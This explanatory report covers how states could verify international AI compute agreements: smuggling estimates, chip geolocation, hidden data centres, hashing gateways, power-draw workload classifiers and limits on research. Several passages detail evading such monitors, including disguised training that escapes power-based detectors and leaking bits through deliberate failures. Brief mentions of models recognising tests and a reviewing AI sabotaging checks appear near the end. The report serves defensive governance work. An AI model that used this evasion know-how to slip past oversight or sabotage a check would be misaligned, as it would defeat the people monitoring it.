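Other estimates are similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, and Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. These two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its estimate of sales inside China on the CNAS model.

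Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Tracing individual shipments reveals far less. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million and university purchases worth another $1.7 million. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips named in the documents.

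### Checking where a chip is

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert. A tracker can expose a route and the people who run it. But it follows only one shipment, and smugglers who know about the practice can look for the device.

A more ambitious idea is to have the chips themselves prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A slow connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. CNAS recommends that American regulators make foreign buyers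 prove periodically that their chips are not in China. The authorities could not locate a chip that stopped replying, but they would know which chip it was and who had bought it.

The chip industry has reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that they could do it. This is Foster's account, and he has nothing in writing. Still, it is difficult to argue that the technology does not exist, because Nvidia announced around the beginning of December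 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location tracking, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a separate objection, that building a location feature into every chip would give hackers another way to attack the systems that depend on those chips.

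The bill may not lead to location signals anyway. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and periodic inspections at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason.

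In early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

If enacted, the bill would help Washington much more with future smuggling than with a secret Chinese programme. It covers only American chips sold abroad, so it excludes Huawei's chips and would not help China find undeclared sites in the United States. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries without smuggling them, and even a perfect search of Chinese territory would miss that computing power. The US government has begun to restrict this route too. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia,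 Singapore, Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries.

### Informants

People can reveal things about a site that instruments can't detect, including its purpose. In 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Data centres require builders, electricians, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might disclose a site. As with the other methods, smaller sites are less likely to be exposed, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

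Rewards might bring more informants forward. CNAS proposed copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011 and helped bring in at least $7 billion in penalties. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to create a similar programme for tips about illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

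This should work best on traders and shipping agents in third countries, who can collect the money and have little loyalty to either government. But an engineer in a secret state laboratory could be charged with espionage for talking to a foreign government. Some proposals for AI agreements therefore include legal protection for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, but each government would have to trust the other to honour them.

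### Sites built to be hidden

Most of the detection limits above assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that once a state does try, its rival can no longer rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also warn that researchers have studied deliberate concealment very little, so the range is a judgement rather than a measurement.

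*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), one of the few detailed studies in this area, considers whether a state could secretly train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. Such a site would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Existing underwater data centres are much smaller. Microsoft's trial off Orkney, from 2018 to 2020, used 240 kilowatts, and a partly submerged Chinese facility near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

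Power and cooling are manageable for a data centre at sea, since existing undersea cables carry far larger loads and seawater removes heat well. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs are done by hand, such as unplugging a connector or cleaning an optical fibre. Teague and colleagues think that a wealthy state could compensate with a great deal of spare equipment, though this would take a lot of money and time.

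A working data centre on the seabed would be hard to detect. Satellites cannot see objects 30 metres down, and in most coastal waters currents would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. The electrical transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick this up, which is normally inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make the same sound.

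Building the site would be much more conspicuous. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which suggests that few shipyards could make the pressure-resistant hulls. About 60 ships can lay undersea cables, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can handle power cables of the necessary size, and most are easy to track. Frequent repairs would also bring ships back to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where construction attracts less notice and technicians can reach the machines.

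### How chances of detection add up

A verifier gets more than one attempt. If it has a probability *p* of finding a hidden site in any one year, and each year is independent of the others, its chance of finding the site within *n* years is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an undeclared site has a 30% chance of being detected each year, it has a 70% chance of staying hidden for one year and about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of staying hidden for three. The chance of detection is therefore about 66% after three years and 83% after five. The same arithmetic applies to different methods used at once. If satellites, power records and informants had independent chances of 30%, 20% and 10% of finding the site in a year, together they would have about a 50% chance.

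Independence is doubtful in both cases. A site that satellites missed this year because it is underground will still be underground next year. Suppose half of all hidden sites can never be found, while the other half have a 60% chance of discovery each year. The average chance of discovery in the first year is 30%, as before, but the cumulative chance is only 47% after three years and can never exceed 50%. Methods can also fail together, since one decision about where to build may defeat both cameras and power records. In its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI similarly links the periods within 2025, because treating them as independent would have made the result look too certain.

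Evidence from one year can help the verifier in others. A defector or an arrested smuggler can reveal years of earlier activity, and analysts can use suspicions recorded in one year to decide where to point their satellites in the next.

A government that wants to stop a forbidden training run also has to find the site before the run ends. Suppose the chance of discovery is 30% a year and, optimistically, that each year's chance is independent of the others. A site with 10,000 H100s then has a 94% chance of being discovered during the eight years it needs for 10²⁷ FLOP, but only about a 3% chance during the 29 days it needs for 10²⁵. For the lower limits, the verifier's best opportunity comes before the chips are switched on. Huawei's first building at Horinger took 20 months from the clearing of the land to operation. At the same annual rate, the chance of discovery over 20 months would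 be 45%. The true figure may be higher, because it is easier to notice building work in satellite images than to recognise a finished building.

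## Checking what declared data centres are used for

A state could declare all its data centres and still break an agreement inside them. Engineers could train a forbidden model at a site officially used only to answer customers' questions. Satellite images and chip counts would not reveal this.

The prover is the party that runs the chips and has to show that it is following the rules. The verifier, which could be the rival government or an international body, has to establish that the chips ran only what the prover declared. The prover has to demonstrate this without giving away its model weights, training methods or customers' data. Inspectors with unlimited access to the machines could find out what was running on them, but they could also copy it.

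### Two goals and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the problem into two goals, each with two parts. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for months.

- *Declared work follows the rules.* The verifier confirms that models and their outputs came about as the prover says, and that the models, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test.
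- *There is no undeclared work.* The verifier confirms that the declared work accounts for all the use of known data centres, and that the prover has no hidden ones.

All of this except the search for hidden sites depends on evidence from inside the data centre. The parts also depend on each other. For example, a good safety score is useless if the prover tested a different model from the one it uses.

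Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle work alone, and they differ enough that a method of defeating one would not automatically defeat the rest.

| Layer | How it works | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Some versions are common, but not secure enough to rely on against a state |
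| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between machines, for comparison with the declared work | Ordinary taps are in commercial use; versions for treaties are designs |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, and trusted computers re-run some of the work | Small experiments and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to set up |
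| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents in other fields |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use, without the other side's consent |

The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

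### One check from start to finish

The idea of verifying AI rules by monitoring hardware goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Later researchers cite it for two elements of today's designs. One is a chip that logs its own activity for later analysis. The other is to re-run part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, as Scher and Thiergart describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

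A log kept by the chip is useful only if both governments trust the chip. A 2026 design avoids this by monitoring the cables instead. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, place a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A working paper by Cankaya (2026), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a complete check around the same idea. With one customer's question as the example, it would go like this:

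1. *Seal the site.* Guards, cameras and inspections make sure that data can enter or leave only through the monitored cables.
2. *Fingerprint the traffic.* The question arrives and the model's answer leaves. Devices on the cable compute a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the original. The devices hash everything, including file transfers and maintenance, without knowing what any of it is.
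3. *Commit to the record.* The hashes go to the verifier, and both sides store them with the time of arrival. The prover keeps the original data and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job. It can no longer change the data without creating a mismatch.
4. *Choose samples at random.* At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The prover could not have known which ones when it did the work.
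5. *Produce the originals.* The prover feeds the matching data into isolated computers inside its own site, which confirm that the data produce the same hashes.
6. *Re-run the work.* The computers put the same question to the same model and compare the result with the recorded answer.
7. *Apply the rules.* Software checks whether the job was training or inference, whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was permitted.
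8. *Release the verdict.* If the computers agree, the verifier learns that the sample passed and nothing else.

Checking training would involve repeating a training step instead of a question. This would be harder because chips exchange far more data during training, so either the monitored boundary would have to surround the whole cluster or the taps would have to handle much heavier traffic.

The check can also end early. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the prover may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault. They also investigate if the checking computers give different results from one another, and in that case no verdict is released from the room.

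The design does not require both sides to trust the same processor. This matters because a manufacturer can hide sabotage in a modern chip so well that even an electron microscope may miss it. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The gateway instead relies on an optical splitter, which sends the same light signal down two cables. The splitter can be as simple as a pair of fused glass fibres, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope. When the verifier's device sends out a hash, the prover receives an identical copy, recomputes the hash from its own record of the traffic, and confirms that the device sent nothing else. Where the gateway needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly, so neither can choose the result.

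The re-run follows the same principle. Cankaya proposes at least three sets of computers, one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. In each set, ordinary AI chips do the heavy calculation under the control of a small, secure computer. This computer gives the chips the question but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot simply copy it.

Re-running a computation on AI chips does not always give identical results, because tiny rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. Engineers can fix that order, though the chips then run more slowly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead proposes a design that limits how much information a cheater could hide in the differences. Suppose a model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000. A token that nobody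 can check could carry log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, of secret information. If the re-run leaves only two equally likely tokens, the limit falls to one bit. So far there is only a plan for a prototype.

Gateways at the boundary do not stop secret work inside it. They are meant to stop anyone from getting the results out unnoticed, which only works if there is no other way out. After a three-week study, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimated that physical defences costing less than 1% of the price of the cluster could make other routes too slow to be useful. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that advocates international limits on AI development. Cankaya, Scher and Thiergart also wrote their papers there.)

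### How many samples are enough

Re-running everything would take about as much computing power as the original work, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* records at random. The chance of finding at least one false record has the same form as the chance of finding a hidden site over several years:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. If the share of false records is halved, roughly twice as many checks are needed for the same chance.

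| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records. Three hundred checks work as well on a billion records as on a million, so sampling is practical for very large data centres.

Whether a 1% violation matters depends on the size of the site. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. One per cent of that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to break a training-run limit of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁷. To catch a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to detect a violation of 0.08%. If every record covers the same amount of computing, doing so takes about 3,700 checks, which is still a small number for an automated system.

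The formula also assumes that the re-run detects every false record checked. If it detected only half of them, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If technical faults spoil one in a thousand re-runs of honestly declared jobs, 300 checks have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, which at that fault rate would mean thousands of false alarms daily. He therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps for investigating a mismatch, though he doesn't specify the steps.

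How likely detection needs to be depends partly on what it takes to deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. The penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but 20 times as large if it is 5%. But the rule works only for a cheater who has something to lose. A government that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting advantage over its rival might accept almost any penalty.

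### What power meters can show

Sampling cannot expose work that left no record. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a way to bound how much of this work could have taken place. The prover keeps a register of what each chip did and when, the verifier confirms the entries, and they add up the unexplained hours. In a year, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the register accounts for 97% of their time, the other 3% is enough for 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In that unexplained time, the site alone could not have exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could have exceeded one of 10²⁴.

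A power meter could in theory check the total, since every operation uses energy. The relationship is:

P = *r* × F + P₀

Here *P* is the metered power, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation and *P*₀ is the power used for everything else. The verifier knows only *P*. If a declared job could legitimately use anything from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours, a verifier who sees a reading of 100 cannot rule out 20 megawatt-hours of other work.

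Power readings are a useful addition to re-running a data centre's declared work but a poor substitute for it, because they can miss a lot of hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much they could miss on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a chip's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than the declared kind.) A schedule designed to avoid detection could hide at least 41%. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. If that figure held for 10,000 H100s, it would still allow about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work a year.

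Meters are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between intense calculation and a pause to exchange results, a steady rhythm that inference lacks. Being able to distinguish the two could be enough for an agreement that restricts large training runs but not inference.

If nobody tries to disguise the work, training is easy to tell apart from other computing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their program identified training with 98.2% accuracy. It flagged about 3% of other work as training, so 10,000 such jobs would produce around 300 false alarms. An operator who controls the software could falsify these readings,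 though Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by using a probe that the verifier would own, placed around the chip's power cables. Their method distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy.

Both teams then disguised the training. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari improved the disguises and then the detector, and accuracy on the hardest cases ranged from 43% to 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises, even though the disguise being tested was new to it. It caught only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at that disguise raised this to at least 98%, but that is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle a new disguise.

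Another approach is to record what the declared work looks like and flag anything that differs, so inspectors don't have to predict how hidden work might be disguised. Kimpson tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that he inserted into inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but the same rate across 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

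The method depends heavily on the original recording. If some declared work is missing from it, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which reveals the problem. If the operator manages to train during the recording, the monitor may not raise an alarm about hidden training later. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag.

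A power meter on the whole building would be much easier to install than one on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that, in simulations, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The best disguise escaped notice in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale trials, that disguise also required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. If the same held for large models, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take between 19 months and almost three years instead of under ten months, so a state that cheated could fall behind its rivals even if it escaped detection.

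In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion. Experiments since then have partly filled that gap, but none has tested the realistic case, in which a well-funded team with months to prepare tries to deceive monitors in a working data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200, and Kimpson used a single H200 from the same hosting company. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight chips. The whole-building results come from simulated data.

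### Checks inside the chip and outside it

Some of the necessary technology, called confidential computing, is already built into Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. The chip processes data in a protected area and can prove which program it is running. Two parties can use it to test a model without the tester seeing the weights or the owner seeing the questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable today for small-scale, low-sensitivity work.

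New features would take much longer. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty, including on-chip meters that count operations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that a new feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. The additional circuits need not be large. One proposal would add 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, that together make up about 0.5% of an H100.

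Trust is a bigger obstacle than space. The Oxford group's main report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), points out that nobody can verify an advanced chip's complete structure without destroying it. China would have to trust that an American-designed monitor inside an Nvidia chip did nothing beyond monitoring, and the United States would have to trust the same of a Chinese-designed monitor inside a Huawei chip.

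Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the AI chip could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work. Technicians can add these devices to existing data centres, and the devices can use older, simpler chips, which the two sides might manufacture together. Scher and Thiergart discuss a compromise in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and compares the chip's memory with the declared work. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

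Another of their proposals would restrict the chips instead of monitoring them. Technicians would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text answers are small enough to pass through the slow connections, but the updates that chips exchange during a large training run are too big, so the groups could not train a model together efficiently. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not to the prover's code.

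Baker and colleagues expect checks inside the chip to eventually have the smallest margin of error. On these timetables, though, an agreement that had to take effect within a year or two would rely on external devices, people and whatever security features the chips already had.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

Harack and colleagues assessed several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that developers could spread training across many small sites and that a treaty might have to cover secret military work. They concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and that rules on AI-enabled weapons would be difficult to verify even then.

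Their preferred system resembles the check above, but the re-runs would take place in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya would keep the re-runs inside the prover's own site. With a neutral centre, the verifier would not have to rely on a building that its rival controls, but the prover would have to send its most valuable data off-site.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, listing the division of computing power between training and inference among the things verifiers could check now or in the near future. The 2026 experiments support this for an operator who cooperates, but not yet for a state trying to cheat.

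If governments reached an agreement before the verification technology was ready, they could give inspectors more access in place of some of it. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but noted that inspectors can count chips, install cameras and seek temporary permission to examine code. A quick agreement is therefore possible, though it would be more intrusive and so harder for rivals to accept.

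Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of verification. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of a large-scale network system open. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept verification only if it added less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Those targets, which are not estimates of the actual cost, come to $1 billion and $100 million for a data centre with $10 billion of hardware. The closest thing to an engineering estimate covers only a demonstration gateway, which Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could develop in a few months from fairly cheap parts.

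The prover has to store everything the gateway hashed, which should be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues cautiously assume that each token of an answer is sent in about 200 bytes of packaging. A billion answers a day of 1,000 tokens each would then take up 200 terabytes a day, which is well within the means of a large cloud company.

### Espionage and untested equipment

A government may object that its rival's monitoring equipment would also be ideal for spying. The main safeguard is that only hashes and verdicts leave the site, and the government gets a copy of everything its rival receives. The government can also pass the signals through its own equipment first, to remove any information hidden in their timing or light.

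These safeguards are least convincing in the room where the re-runs happen. The verifier's computers there handle real model weights and customer data, and Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A computer could leak one bit by failing on purpose, since the other side would notice that no verdict came out. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such failures, with an investigation once it is reached. The room might hold only three racks, so guarding it closely is more practical than guarding a whole data centre to the same standard.

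Harack and colleagues suggest that states could introduce checks gradually, keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment and delay verification until the information it would reveal is less valuable. A delay of three months might be acceptable when one state is years ahead, but if the two are only weeks apart, the verifier could learn of a violation after the cheater has used its lead.

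Verification could also give too much power to whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues are particularly wary of mechanisms that can both monitor a chip and switch it off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They would also exempt small-scale computing.

The other common objection is that states would rely on equipment that does not exist yet. Supporters reply that engineers can assemble most of it from familiar parts. Deutsche Börse, for example, monitors traffic on its Frankfurt exchange with 60 tapping devices, and about 100 American telecommunications providers have equipment for court-ordered interception. But those systems do not have to withstand a hostile state that owns the building. Cankaya lists several parts of his design that nobody has built or tested, including a secure way to signal that the two sides' processors have given different results. He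 also warns that a state could build a private copy of the system and practise defeating it.

Overlapping checks make this harder because an attack would have to defeat all of them at once, every time. Only tests can show how much harder. Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for teams that try to break the equipment. Each government could start without the other's permission by trying the equipment in its own country's data centres, and could use the same methods to enforce its own laws.

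## Limits on research, and why checks weaken over time

A limit on the size of training runs would become less effective every year, even if both states obeyed it. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so a model of a given ability takes less and less compute to build. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the common estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. A state that wanted to train it secretly within a year would then need about 80 H100s instead of 8,000, and no known method reliably finds a site that small.

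Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would force inspectors to look for smaller sites. They could instead restrict research into ways to train with less computing power. Such research is harder to check than a training run because researchers need chips only to test their ideas. How easily inspectors can detect it therefore depends on how many chips the tests take.

### How much compute an idea needs

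Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the initial training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how much computing the experiments in the original paper took. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models, came out of experiments totalling about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. Eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could repeat those experiments in three and a half hours.

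Barnett counted only the published experiments, so his figures leave out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. But the researchers had little reason to save compute, and they would have more reason to under a cap. The compute required is also growing. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, which would still fit in a building with ordinary cooling equipment.

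*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging for verifiers. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements, added estimates from other studies, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seems to appear only in large training runs. For example, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers estimated that switching designs gave a 352-fold gain. Balancing model size and training data better added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up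 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct.

That is a long extrapolation, since the study's largest model had 29 million parameters. The exact multipliers also depend heavily on how the LSTM curve continues, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

The two findings are compatible, because the transformer is an example of both. Its inventors needed only eight chips, but its full value became clear only at a much larger scale. A small secret laboratory could therefore produce promising ideas but have trouble telling which were worth using. Companies do pay for large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. This suggests that a verifier's best opportunity comes when researchers move an idea from a few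 chips to many, though it doesn't prove that the other 90% was necessary.

### What inspectors could check

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research, but leaves open which research to ban. He bases his analysis on a draft treaty from MIRI, where Barnett also works.

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state may run a secret project with hidden data centres and professional security. An established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, may break the rules at sites inspectors already know about. Academics and small groups may continue the research out of conviction, though probably slowly unless they find a fundamentally new approach. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Criminal law should deter companies and academics.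 But the most important case between the United States and China is a secret state project, and a government that runs one will not prosecute its own staff.

His 28 mechanisms fall into four groups. Five of them, including all three in the last group, make violations less likely but are not really verification.

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or deterring covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
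| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans, capability tests |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Security for model weights, algorithms and data |

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the defences against secret projects. He proposes anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. The asylum would probably matter most to a scientist in a state laboratory. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance the frontier, so a secret programme would have to recruit from a group whose members often know each other.

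Inspectors could also interview these researchers regularly about their recent work. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from a hostile foreign questioner but also put an official of the suspected government in the room.

If suspicion remained, inspectors could ask for a search at short notice. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants for buildings, files and computers. Researchers find it hard to work without notes and records of their experiments, so inspectors might find written evidence even if the chips were gone.

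For declared developers, Scher favours automated checks. An AI would read all the code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only what bears on the rules, for instance that a program contains a new training algorithm. Nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that every piece of code went through the review. The reviewing AI would also have to be competent, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the check. Washington and Beijing would both have to trust it, and they have the same difficulty trusting each other's chips.

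A related check is to look for secretly developed methods when a state uses them at scale. A secret project could develop a better algorithm on a few dozen hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors there would compare each training run's code with the methods known when the agreement began. A state with a large hidden site could avoid this check, so it works only alongside the search for undeclared data centres.

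The last important check is on results. If an agreement froze both compute and research, models should stop improving, and testers could treat an unexplained jump in ability as a warning. But they could test only models they had access to, and no one running a secret project would submit its models. Developers also can't predict precisely how much ability a given amount of compute and data will produce, and some models can recognise when they are being tested, so a surprising score would be a reason to investigate but not enough to accuse anyone of breaking the agreement.

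### How similar checks have worked before

Biological weapons are a close precedent, because governments can develop them in laboratories that look like ordinary ones. Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from the University of Maryland. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty.

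The United States had accused the Soviet Union since 1984 of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but it took a well-placed defector to expose the Soviet weapons programme, as Leitenberg (1996) recounts in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*. The defector reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, and Russia admitted to it only in 1992. That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits, but by May 1996 Western visitors had still not entered the Russian military's own laboratories. Two more defectors provided much of what the West learned in the meantime.

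This record supports Scher's faith in informants, but it also shows that a verifier may have to wait a long time for one. Suspicion can persist on the other side too. The United States did end its biological weapons programme, but in the late 1960s it had run a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret one. That campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

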